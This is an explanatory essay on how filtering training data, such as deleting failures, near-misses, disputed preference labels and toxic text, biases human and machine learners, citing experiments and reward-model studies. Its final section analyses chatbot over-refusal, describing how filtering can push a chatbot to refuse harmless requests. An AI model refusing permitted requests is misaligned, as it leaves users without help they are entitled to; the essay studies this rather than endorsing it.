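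Progress is much slower when the actions are similar. In Russo's two-action example, the policy would need about 230 rounds to choose the better action 99% of the time. For tasks with many steps, the number of rounds needed for Brun and Sun's guarantee may be enormous, although they note that typical problems may need far fewer.

The result has two limits that matter for human data. First, "best possible" means the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took. If no recorded driver reversed out of a blocked lane, filtering the recordings cannot teach the car to do so. Second, the proof assumes exact knowledge of how well each action does under each new policy. A model that practises can estimate this from fresh attempts, but a fixed archive of human demonstrations contains only attempts made under the original policy.

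Repeated filtering also doesn't correct a bad definition of success. If a developer kept only payoffs above 0.99 in Russo's 100-option example, repeated filtering would lead the policy towards the option that exceeded 0.99 most often, which would be one of the volatile ones.

### The missing price of a risk

To weigh a risk, a learner needs to know how often it ends badly and how much is lost when it does. The kept successes show neither. The 150 kept episodes in the first example would be the same if the small gamble lost 600 instead of 6, or if the player had gambled only 50 times and won every time. Russo's guarantee does not provide this information because it concerns how often the policy succeeds, so it treats a scratched bumper and a fatal crash as equal if both count as failures.

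A learner that infers values has the same difficulty. Suppose carrying the table through the narrow door in the furniture example scratches it only half the time, and a developer keeps only the trips that left it undamaged. The records show some people squeezing through the door and others taking the long way round, all without scratches. The learner can't infer from these records that the second group were avoiding a risk. It might conclude that they didn't mind losing a few minutes, and a robot designed to save time would then use the door.

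A developer who has good reason to delete the failed recordings can still keep a record of how often each choice failed and how bad the failures were. In the gambling game, this record would be enough to show that the safe action is better. Keeping one for driving would be harder, because someone would first have to decide which manoeuvres count as the same choice.

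## How people learn from records with and without failures

People also judge risks from incomplete records. Psychologists and management researchers have studied what people conclude when failures are missing, and whether they learn more when failures are included. Some findings result only from which cases are in the sample, so they apply to any learner. Others depend on pride, attention or encouragement, so how they apply to machines is less clear.

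### Firms that survived

In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell (2003) argues that studying existing firms misleads people about what makes firms succeed. Many failed firms have disappeared, and books and the business press concentrate on successful ones. Risky practices can therefore seem to improve performance even if they make no difference on average when failed firms are included.

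Suppose 100 firms put all their money into one product, and half of them gain 10 while the other half lose 10. Another 100 firms spread their money over several products, and half gain 2 while the other half lose 2. A loss of 10 bankrupts a firm.

| Strategy | Average result, all firms | Survivors | Average result, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Several products | 0 | 100 | 0 |

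Neither strategy is better on average, but among the survivors, betting on one product seems to earn 10 more. Two thirds of the survivors spread their money across products, so an observer who copied their most common strategy would do the same. An observer who compared the survivors' average results, or read only about the 50 most profitable firms, would bet on one product. As in the gambling example, a stricter filter makes the risky choice look better. Denrell expects unreliable and poorly informed practices to look better than they are for the same reason.

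Adding the failed firms back may not be enough if people judge them by outcome. Denrell, quoted by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2004), says people credit a decision to visionary management if it works and call it reckless if it fails.

Denrell's argument concerns what the records contain. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) tested how people use such records. Their large randomised experiment showed participants successful firms whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated. Participants then bet on a new firm and were paid in a way that gave them a reason to bet honestly. The examples led them to false conclusions even though they acknowledged that the examples were biased.

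Selection can also stop favouring skill. In a simple model where skill is unrelated to risk-taking, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that the average skill of survivors may rise and then fall. Russo found a similar reversal when the threshold for success became too high.

### Giving up after a bad result

Learners can also become too cautious because of how they collect their own evidence. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) suggest that people and organisations often seem to dislike risk and change because they repeat what has worked and stop trying what has not. They call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Observers usually attribute the apparent dislike to character or culture.

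Suppose 100 people can choose between a familiar option worth 0 and a new one that either gains 3 or loses 1, with equal probability. The new option is worth 1 on average. Each person tries it once, and 50 lose and never try it again, so they keep believing it is worth −1. The other 50 start by overrating it at 3, but they keep trying it and their estimates fall towards 1. Even if none of these 50 gives up, the average estimate across all 100 people will be about 0, which is 1 below the true average. Some of them will probably have an early run of losses and give up, lowering the average estimate further.

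If the new option always returned 1, nobody would give it up. The hot stove effect therefore biases people against options with variable results, while studying only survivors biases people towards them.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes the mechanism for learning algorithms in general. A learner that pursues what looks good and avoids what looks bad will correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. Denrell extends the theory to learners that still choose the worse-looking option, but less often. For example, if a few unlucky drops during practice made a robot almost stop using a good grasp, it could keep underestimating that grasp.

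Keeping every failure would not help that robot, because its record already includes them all. The record lacks the later attempts that would have shown the drops were bad luck, so the robot needs to try the grasp more times.

### Near-misses that reassure people

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people tend to treat a near-miss as a success, although it could serve as a warning because luck helped prevent a failure. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. They rated the manager similarly after a near-miss and a success, and significantly differently after a failure.

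In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near-misses. Across this and related experiments, information about near-misses led people to choose a riskier option because the danger felt smaller, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

Some reassurance may be reasonable, because every attempt that doesn't end in failure is weak evidence of safety. But the details of a near-miss can point the other way. Suppose a driver pulls out into small gaps ten times without a crash, and on three of those occasions another driver has to brake hard. Judged by outcome, the manoeuvre has a perfect record. If one driver in ten is too distracted to brake in time, the same ten episodes imply a crash rate of

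(3 × 0.1) / 10 = 3%.

Nobody could make this estimate from a record that listed only ten successes.

How people respond to a near-miss also depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near‐Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see one as a disaster that did not happen underestimate later dangers and take more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect and encourages precautions. AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, a summary for safety professionals, concludes that people are much more likely to find near-misses reassuring than alarming.

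Keeping near-misses in training data without labelling them can mislead a model. Filtering by outcome has this effect because it counts near-misses as successes. If a driver pulls out into a small gap and narrowly avoids a crash, behaviour cloning would teach a car to do the same, and inverse reinforcement learning could infer that the driver considered the gap acceptable. Deleting the near-misses would avoid both problems but would remove evidence about how close is too close.

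A useful label would record what nearly went wrong. An overall score from human raters may not capture this, since participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one. For driving, a developer could record the smallest gap between the cars or how hard the other driver braked.

### Training people with errors

*Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance* (Joung, Hesketh and Neal, 2006) reports the human experiment most like training on filtered data. Fifty-nine experienced firefighters who were learning to command at incidents studied cases based on real events. One group's cases included commanders' errors that had severe consequences, while the other group's cases had no errors. When both groups then read new scenarios, the group that had studied errors identified more of the problems in how the fires had been handled.

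The sample was small, and spotting a problem on paper is different from commanding at a fire. The case studies also showed the consequences of each error, so the failures were in effect labelled. The skill tested is closer to that of a reward model, which judges behaviour, than to that of a policy, which acts. The experiment supports keeping labelled failures to train reward models more than it supports training policies to imitate them.

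In a larger body of research, people make the errors themselves. In error management training, trainees get little guidance, work on hard tasks and hear encouragement such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (2008), combined 24 studies (2,183 participants) that compared this training with step-by-step instruction or with exploration that did not encourage errors.

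Keith and Frese found an overall effect of 0.44, measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of their scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person trained with errors did better than about 67% of the comparison group.

The benefit depended heavily on the test. Performance during training showed no significant advantage, but the effect was 0.56 on tests given afterwards. The effect was 0.20 on tasks similar to those practised and 0.80 on tasks that required a new solution. An evaluation on familiar tasks could therefore miss most of the benefit, and the same could happen when evaluating self-driving cars.

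However, the human results don't isolate the value of errors, because trainees who had to manage errors also explored more than those who followed instructions. Compared with exploration alone, the effect was only 0.19. People who explore make errors anyway, so this figure measures the effect of encouraging errors, not of making them. Keith and Frese's earlier work suggests that the training helps people control their frustration and monitor their own progress, and keeping mistakes in a dataset doesn't by itself do either.

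Some studies found the opposite. People who followed step-by-step instructions did better by about 0.75 standard deviations on one electronic search task, and people told to avoid errors did better by 0.50 on a decision-making task. One possible reason is that learners gain little from errors they cannot recognise. The average effect was significant only on tasks with clear feedback, but the difference between tasks with clear and unclear feedback was not itself significant. Twenty-one of the 24 studies taught people to use software or search databases, so the results may not apply to physical skills.

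The evidence that people learn from making errors on purpose is weaker. Some researchers have reported that people remember material better after deliberately giving wrong answers, but *Two Failures to Replicate the Derring Effect* reports two unsuccessful attempts to reproduce this.

### Learning less from "incorrect"

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach found in *Not Learning From Failure* (2019) that failure can undermine learning. In five studies with 1,674 participants, people chose between two possible answers and were told whether they were right, which revealed the correct answer either way. On a later test, people who had been wrong did worse than people who had been right. In one of the studies, which Eskreis-Winkler describes in *Oops!*, more than 300 telemarketers answered ten questions about customer service. The researchers argue that failure threatens people's self-image, so they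 stop paying attention. Participants learned just as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes.

Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, repeated the experiment in two preregistered studies with 260 participants each. Participants guessed the meanings of symbols in an invented language, then took a test on which random guessing would score 50%. The researchers told some of them that they would lose money for wrong test answers instead of earning it for right ones, although the payments were the same. In the second study, they also showed some participants the correct answer after each guess.

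| Condition | Test score after "incorrect" | Test score after "correct" | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money described as a gain | 52% | 88% | 1.23 |
| Money described as a loss | 70% | 79% | 0.26 |
| No correct answer shown | 62% | 86% | 0.71 |
| Correct answer shown | 75% | 85% | 0.31 |

The original effects ranged from 0.51 to 0.72, so the replication was strong. People never learned more from failure than from success, though the gap was no longer significant when they faced a loss or saw the correct answer. The evidence that showing the answer narrows the gap is weaker than it looks in the table, because a direct test of that change was significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences in personality and attitude.

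*Learning from failure* (2024) describes six further preregistered experiments with 1,306 participants. Four reproduced the original effect. But when the task followed a rule and participants received brief instructions on it after the feedback, the disadvantage of failure disappeared, and in some conditions people learned new material better after failure.

Researchers dispute whether the original task measures learning at all. The test reverses the earlier question, so someone who guessed that the first symbol meant an animal, for instance, is then asked which symbol means a stationary object. A person who ignored the feedback and stuck to the original guess would choose the second symbol, which is correct only if the original guess was right. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* argues that such consistency could produce the gap even if both groups learned equally.

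The first row of the table shows that this is possible. Suppose 40% of people in both groups learned from the feedback, 37% stuck to their original guess and the rest answered at random. The scores would be about 52% after failure and 88% after success, as Keith and colleagues found. That doesn't prove that people behaved this way, and a reply to the commentary in *Psychological Science* argues that consistency does not explain the original results. But *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (Fishbach, 2026) lists consistency with a first intuition as one of two obstacles in this task, along with the emotional one.

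Fishbach also concludes that people learn more from failure than from passive study, such as reading questions and answers together. This helps reconcile the research on error training with the other research, because Keith and Frese mostly compared active practice with following instructions, while the guessing experiments compared two kinds of feedback on the same activity.

### From human learners to machines

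The statistical biases carry over most directly, and a developer can correct for them only with information about what is missing.

The effect of wounded pride on human learning is a poor reason to delete failures from training data, because nothing suggests that a parameter update works less well when the example shows a mistake. Language models can do worse after errors in a conversation, but that may be because they tend to continue the pattern. Even people learned no less from failures than from successes when the failures were someone else's, and demonstrations always start as someone else's behaviour.

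Machines do share people's difficulty in extracting information from a failure. When there are only two options, "incorrect" identifies the answer as well as "correct" does, but when there are ten, it leaves nine possibilities. A robot's arm can move in far more than ten ways, so a bare record of failure will often teach the robot little. DAgger avoids this by having an expert supply the right action, much as Keith and colleagues showed people the correct answer.

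People's attitudes to failure also affect which records exist. Fishbach describes a game with three boxes, containing a gain of 80 cents, a gain of 20 cents and a loss of 20 cents. Before choosing a box, players can learn where either the smaller gain or the loss is. Players who learn where the loss is can avoid it and average 50 cents from the other two boxes. Players who learn where the smaller gain is can average at most 30 cents, by choosing between the other two. About a third of players still asked for the location of the smaller gain.

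Fishbach also cites evidence that teachers share their successes but not their failures, even when they can share anonymously, and that published psychotherapy cases rarely report failures.

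## Preference data: removing disagreement and doubtful comparisons

Filtering preference pairs removes opinions rather than actions. Some of those opinions are mistakes and others reflect differences in what people want, and filtering by agreement removes both. There is strong evidence that this filtering improves reward models, but most of the tests check whether a model picks the response the majority preferred, not whether it accurately estimates the size of that majority.

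### How votes become scores

To fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, developers look for the scores that best predict the raters' votes. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, and d is A's score minus B's. Training looks for the d that minimises

−p × ln P − (1 − p) × ln(1 − P),

where P is the probability of preferring A that the formula gives for a gap of d.

The minimum is where the predicted probability P equals the actual share p, so the gap is d = ln(p / (1 − p)). If 80 of 100 raters prefer a short answer to a thorough one, d is ln 4, or about 1.39.

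If the developer keeps only the majority's verdict, every remaining vote favours the short answer and the second term disappears. The penalty then keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.22 at a gap of 1.39 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5, so there is no best value. The record also looks the same as one for a pair on which all 100 raters agreed.

In practice, a reward model is trained on many similar pairs with a few votes on each, and it has to score similar pairs similarly. This keeps the gap between the two answers' scores finite as long as some labels favor the less popular answer. Suppose five raters judge each pair, and each rater has an independent 80% chance of preferring the short answer.

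| Votes used for training | Labels favouring the short answer | Fitted gap | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five votes | 80% | 1.39 | 100% |
| Majority verdict | 94.2% | 2.79 | 100% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 99.9% | 6.93 | 33% |

Keeping only unanimous pairs multiplies the gap by exactly five. Under these assumptions it would multiply every other gap by five too, so the scores would be overconfident but their relative sizes would still be right. The loss of evidence is more serious. Five raters all agree about 77% of the time when 95% of people prefer one answer, but only 6% of the time when people are evenly split, so the filter deletes most of the close pairs, which are the most informative, as in the scratch example.

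### When a preference looks certain

RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the trained language model close to the model it started from. If the starting model gives two answers equally often, the ideal trained model gives them in the ratio e^(d/τ), where d is the gap between their rewards and τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 1 and a gap of 1.39, it gives the short answer 80% of the time. If the gap is infinite, it always gives the short answer, however strong the penalty.

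Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, conclude that the penalty weakens as preferences approach certainty. Recorded preferences can reach certainty without any filtering. If 80% of people prefer an answer and only three vote, all three will choose it about half the time, making the recorded preference 100% in those cases.

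They do not expect standard RLHF to go to this extreme. Developers regularise reward models, which keeps the scores finite, and can stop training early. The danger is greater with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO keeps the model close to its starting point only at the ideal solution, not during training, so it overfits more easily.

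Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a variant, IPO, that rewards the probability of being preferred instead of its log-odds. The penalty remains effective because a probability can't exceed 1. In the two-answer example with τ = 1, the ideal model would give an answer preferred in 80% of comparisons 57% of the time, and a unanimously preferred answer 62% of the time.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that training on majority labels makes real reward models more confident, but still far from certain. They used MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs and four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's predecessor to HelpSteer3, which has 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on either majority labels or every individual vote. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the model's average confidence in the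 answer it preferred was 67% with all the votes and 79% with majority labels. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the averages were 58% and 66%. The increases on HelpSteer2 were only 3 and 4 percentage points.

### Slips, unclear requests and real differences

An 80/20 split can have several causes that call for different treatment. If everyone prefers the short answer but a fifth of raters click the wrong button, the majority label is correct and a gap of 1.39 is too small. If the request has two meanings, raters may be judging answers to different questions, and the best response may be to ask which one the user meant. If a fifth of people want more detail, the split is accurate, and keeping only the majority label loses that information.

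Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. They then read samples of these pairs and classified the apparent causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
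| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |

In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. In another, the user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One answer described the database software in the first person, and the other imitated its command prompt. MultiPref also had many disagreements about safety and refusals, which are the subject of the next section.

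The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than rater error. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text, which can't fully establish it. Two answers nearly always differ in length or layout, so a reader can find a reason for disagreement even where a rater was careless. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of about 0.6. People also change their minds about close pairs, as the experiment on chatbots' memory showed. Asking the same raters again would help separate the causes, since random slips, unlike stable tastes, would mostly not recur.

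Standard reward models scored many of these disputed pairs almost like pairs on which raters agreed. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed, 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 for ties.

### Keeping, deleting and reversing labels

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for filtering. They gathered 40 million existing preference pairs, most of which contained text written by language models, and kept 26 million.

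The researchers worked in two stages. In the first, people checked a small set of labels using search engines, code execution and AI models. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, found the pairs it got wrong, collected more like them and repeated the process. In the second stage, they trained another reward model on human-checked labels alone. They kept a pair if this model and either the first reward model or the language models agreed with its original label. They also tried adding discarded pairs back with their labels reversed.

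To test the second stage, Liu and colleagues showed people random samples of its decisions. People agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. When two older reward models did the filtering, the figures were 71% and 60%, so about four in ten of their reversals were wrong.

The researchers also compared reward models trained on different versions of an early collection of 16 million pairs. The scores are averages across several benchmarks.

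| Training data | After one round | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered, without human guidance | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered, with human guidance | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed labels | 77.0 | 83.0 |

More data barely helped without filtering. Reversing labels added another four points after eight rounds, which suggests that many discarded pairs were useful comparisons with the wrong answer marked as better. Deleting them lost that information, much as deleting a robot demonstration with the wrong instruction loses the movements it recorded.

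This evidence is most convincing for questions with a correct answer. Language models classified about three quarters of the pairs as objective and a similar share as uncontroversial. Annotators prioritized such pairs and discarded any pair they could not judge. They also followed a written guideline for each pair describing what a good answer should contain, so a rater who wanted something else would count as wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may miss minority preferences and that some discarded pairs may be useful.

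They also give a reason for removing conflicts. In early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as formatting. Adding a description of the preference behind each pair helped prevent this. The researchers call the finding under-studied, but it suggests that part of the harm comes from recording opposite verdicts without their reasons. If one rater wanted a quick answer and another wanted a tutorial, their verdicts conflict only if the data omits what each rater wanted.

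One benchmark category partly tests whether filtering makes a model too decisive. It checks whether a reward model gives similar scores to several equally valid answers while ranking them above wrong ones. With the filtered data, the score on this test rose to 81.2, from 74.1 for an older Skywork model of the same size and type. The average across all six categories rose more, from 73.1 to 84.1. Filtering therefore did not stop the model from recognising ties, at least where the answers were equally correct. The test is weaker evidence about answers that different people would rank in opposite orders.

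### Treating a surprising label as an error

Other methods find doubtful labels without asking anyone. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tracked how well a reward model fitted each pair during training. It called a pair robust if the model fitted it easily, and non-robust if the model kept predicting the opposite label. On ambiguous pairs, the model's fit fluctuated and its predictions were close to random. People also found many of these pairs hard to judge.

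The researchers trained reward models on each kind of pair and used those models to train chatbots. GPT-4 then compared the chatbots' replies with reference answers.

| Reward model's training pairs | Helpfulness: wins | Helpfulness: losses | Harmlessness: wins | Harmlessness: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust only | 40.7% | 21.6% | 64.3% | 17.7% |
| All | 32.0% | 25.0% | 40.3% | 20.7% |
| Non-robust only | 20.3% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 20.0% |
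| Ambiguous only | 25.3% | 47.4% | 23.3% | 18.0% |

Robust pairs alone gave better results than the full collection. This supports filtering, although training on ambiguous pairs alone is a harsh test of their value. They might be useful when added to a set that already contains clear pairs, but the comparison did not include that case.

A model that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes, because it keeps the labels that agree with them. Zhang, Jing and colleagues therefore trained two reward models together and had each choose the best-fitting pairs for the other. Both saw the pairs in order from easy to hard. On a general benchmark, the better of the two scored 77.6%, compared with 73.7% for a single model trained in the same order without filtering. A model that filtered its own data scored 71.2%, worse than the model trained without filtering.

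The researchers also reversed 40% of the training labels at random. Of the 40% of pairs that their method fitted worst, 83% had reversed labels. Poor fit is therefore a good sign of random errors, but minority preferences fit poorly too. If a reward model correctly predicts an 80/20 split, a vote for the popular answer has a penalty of 0.22 and a vote for the other answer 1.61. When the researchers added no errors, the method discarded the worst-fitting 20% of each batch. In a batch of votes split 80/20, it would discard the minority votes and leave a false consensus.

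In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (May 2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues estimated how much noise five widely used preference datasets contain. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look wrong given a model's predictions.

| Collection | Source of the judgments | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
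| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

No one has confirmed these figures as error rates by judging the pairs again. A rate near 50% could mean that the labels are almost random, or that the model could not predict them from the text. The study also scores each answer separately instead of comparing two answers. This could inflate the figures for HH-RLHF and SHP, which are built from comparisons, because a good answer can lose to a better one. Zhang, Jing and colleagues put the noise in HH-RLHF at 20 to 30%, well below Pan's estimate.

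Pan and colleagues list "subjective bias" as a source of noise, alongside tiredness and inattention. Their training method compares each label with predictions for similar texts and leaves out a fixed share of the labels, those that agree least with the predictions. If most people in a dataset prefer short answers, this would tend to leave out the labels of those who don't.

### Tests that reward the majority view

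An accuracy benchmark measures only whether the reward model gives the preferred answer a higher score. If 80% of people prefer the short answer, a model that predicts 80% and a model that predicts 99% are equally accurate. But the training loss, averaged over all the votes, is 0.50 for the first model and 0.93 for the second. The overconfident model's loss is even higher than the 0.69 that a model would get by always predicting 50%.

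Many benchmarks also leave out close comparisons. Liu and colleagues looked through several test sets and found that the preferred answers were clearly better than the rejected ones. They suggest this may be one reason clear, consistent training data raises scores so much. A developer who removes disputed pairs from both the training data and the test cannot see what the reward model lost.

This objection does not explain all the gains. *Two Minds Better Than One* filtered only the training data, and accuracy on held-out pairs from HH-RLHF still rose from 68.1% to 72.4%. Some of the deleted labels must have been misleading, or at least unhelpful for predicting what most raters chose.

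Tests with AI judges have a related problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a language model compare the answers in their two collections and allowed it to declare a tie. On MultiPref, it chose a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed.

They then searched WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judges chatbots' answers to real user requests, for the requests most likely to divide people. Of the 50 most divisive, eight were unclear. In six of those eight, one chatbot asked the user to clarify, and the chatbot that asked lost five times. WildBench is also one of four benchmarks on which Liu and colleagues tested chatbots trained with their reward model. One chatbot's average score rose to 40.9, from 34.4 with an older and larger reward model. This gain is substantial, but a benchmark like WildBench could also reward a chatbot for confidently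 choosing one reading of an unclear request.

### Using the difficult pairs

Instead of deleting disagreement, a reward model can predict it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one to give each answer an average score and a variance, which represents how much people differ about the answer. The difference between two answers' scores then has a distribution. A difference of less than 0.5 points counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference.

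Suppose answer A scores 0.3 points higher than B on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, the model predicts that 74% of raters will call the pair a tie and 25% will slightly prefer A. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 27% will strongly prefer A, 18% will strongly prefer B and only 20% will call it a tie. A Bradley-Terry model represents both cases with a single number, the gap between the scores.

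The researchers tested how accurately each kind of model predicted individual votes and how well it detected pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. The detection score is the chance that the model ranks a disputed pair as more disputed than an agreed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
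|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Average and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probability of each rating from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The Bradley-Terry model trained on all votes detected disputed pairs no better than the model trained on majority labels, although in theory it should have given those pairs smaller gaps in score. Modelling the spread of opinion improved detection with no loss of accuracy. Detection was still modest, perhaps because the text of two answers often reveals little about who will judge them.

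Information about ties and the strength of preferences may also have helped. An earlier method of the same type ignored both, and its accuracy on MultiPref was only 53.3%. It also treated the scores of the two answers as independent, which may explain part of the difference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts DPO's training formula so that developers can use tied pairs instead of discarding them.

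*Learning from Failures* gives extra weight to the kind of pair that *Two Minds Better Than One* discards. Its method, failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, rates each answer by summing two scores. The first comes from a part of the model trained on all the pairs, and the second is a correction trained only on pairs that the model misjudges or scores almost equally. For those pairs, training requires a wider gap between the two answers' scores. The method starts with clear errors and moves on to subtler ones, while gradually reducing the weight of the correction.

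The paper proves that these extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit the data. This makes the inferred reward less ambiguous, but it helps only if the labels are right. A wrong label can exclude the true reward, and requiring a wide gap on a pair that people are evenly split on would make the model predict a strong preference for one option.

The experiments largely avoided this danger because their labels came from a known training process instead of raters with different tastes. The researchers paired replies from an ordinary language model with replies from a version trained to be less toxic, and labeled the less toxic model's replies as preferred. The method recovered the reward better than standard methods did, and a model retrained with the inferred reward became less toxic. Hard pairs can therefore be valuable when their labels are reliable, whereas the artificially reversed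 labels in *Two Minds Better Than One* were hard to fit because they were wrong.

*SP^2DPO* (2026) can give doubtful comparisons a small influence instead of removing them. In DPO, a single setting controls how far each comparison can push the language model away from its starting point. *SP^2DPO* varies this setting from pair to pair, according to what the comparison is about and how reliable the judgment seems. A language model helps make that assessment. If it mistakes an unusual preference for an unreliable one, the method will still give the minority too little weight, but the pair remains in the data and the developer can change its weight later.

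## Chatbots: removing harmful text and training refusals

With chatbots, researchers can directly test whether filtering makes a system too cautious by counting how often it refuses harmless requests. Developers remove toxic or dangerous documents before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Later, when they use preference pairs to teach the model what to refuse, they remove pairs that seem to teach the wrong lesson.

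These filters could cause over-refusal in different ways. Suppose a request has a probability h of being harmful, refusing a harmless request costs c, and helping with a harmful one costs k. Refusing is the better choice when h × k is greater than (1 − h) × c, or equivalently when

h > c / (c + k).

If helping with a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a chatbot should refuse whenever h, the probability that the request is harmful, is above 10%. Chatbots don't do this calculation explicitly, but it helps separate two causes of over-refusal. Removing harmful text from the training data could leave a chatbot poor at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, so that it overestimates h. Removing examples of bad refusals could lead it to act as if c, the harm done by a needless refusal, were close to zero.

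### Toxic text and the ability to recognise it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each to compare ways of selecting pretraining text. To test toxicity filters, they used a classifier called Perspective to score each document from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to contain insults, threats, obscenity or attacks on a group's identity. They removed documents above a threshold, trained a model on the rest and measured how often it produced toxic text. They also fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text and to answer questions. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on an unfiltered collection of web pages.

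| Documents removed | Text kept | Producing toxicity | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved the models' production of toxic text, as intended. But filtering also made the models worse at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Most of the loss was on difficult cases. With the strictest filter, the score on a set of examples designed to fool classifiers fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on another set, ToxiGen, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

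Longpre and colleagues note that the filtered models may have answered questions worse because they had less text to learn from. That explains the results on recognising toxicity less well, because recognition improved by 1.8% when another filter kept only the 46% of the text that most resembled sources such as books and Wikipedia.

Toxicity filters also remove some harmless text, because classifiers like Perspective wrongly label some neutral documents as toxic. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong et al., 2023) cites two earlier studies in which detoxifying the training data marginalised minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. A model trained on the remaining text has fewer examples of words from these dialects or for these identities in ordinary use, so it might overestimate the chance that a request containing them is harmful.

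### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on toxic text makes a model easier to detoxify later. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content, so that these made up 0 to 25% of the total. A lack of clean text therefore can't explain the results.

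They then tried several ways to reduce toxicity. One was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from non-toxic text and shifts the activity away from the toxic side as the model writes. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was on ToxiGen prompts, from 0 to 100.

| Method used after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
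| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

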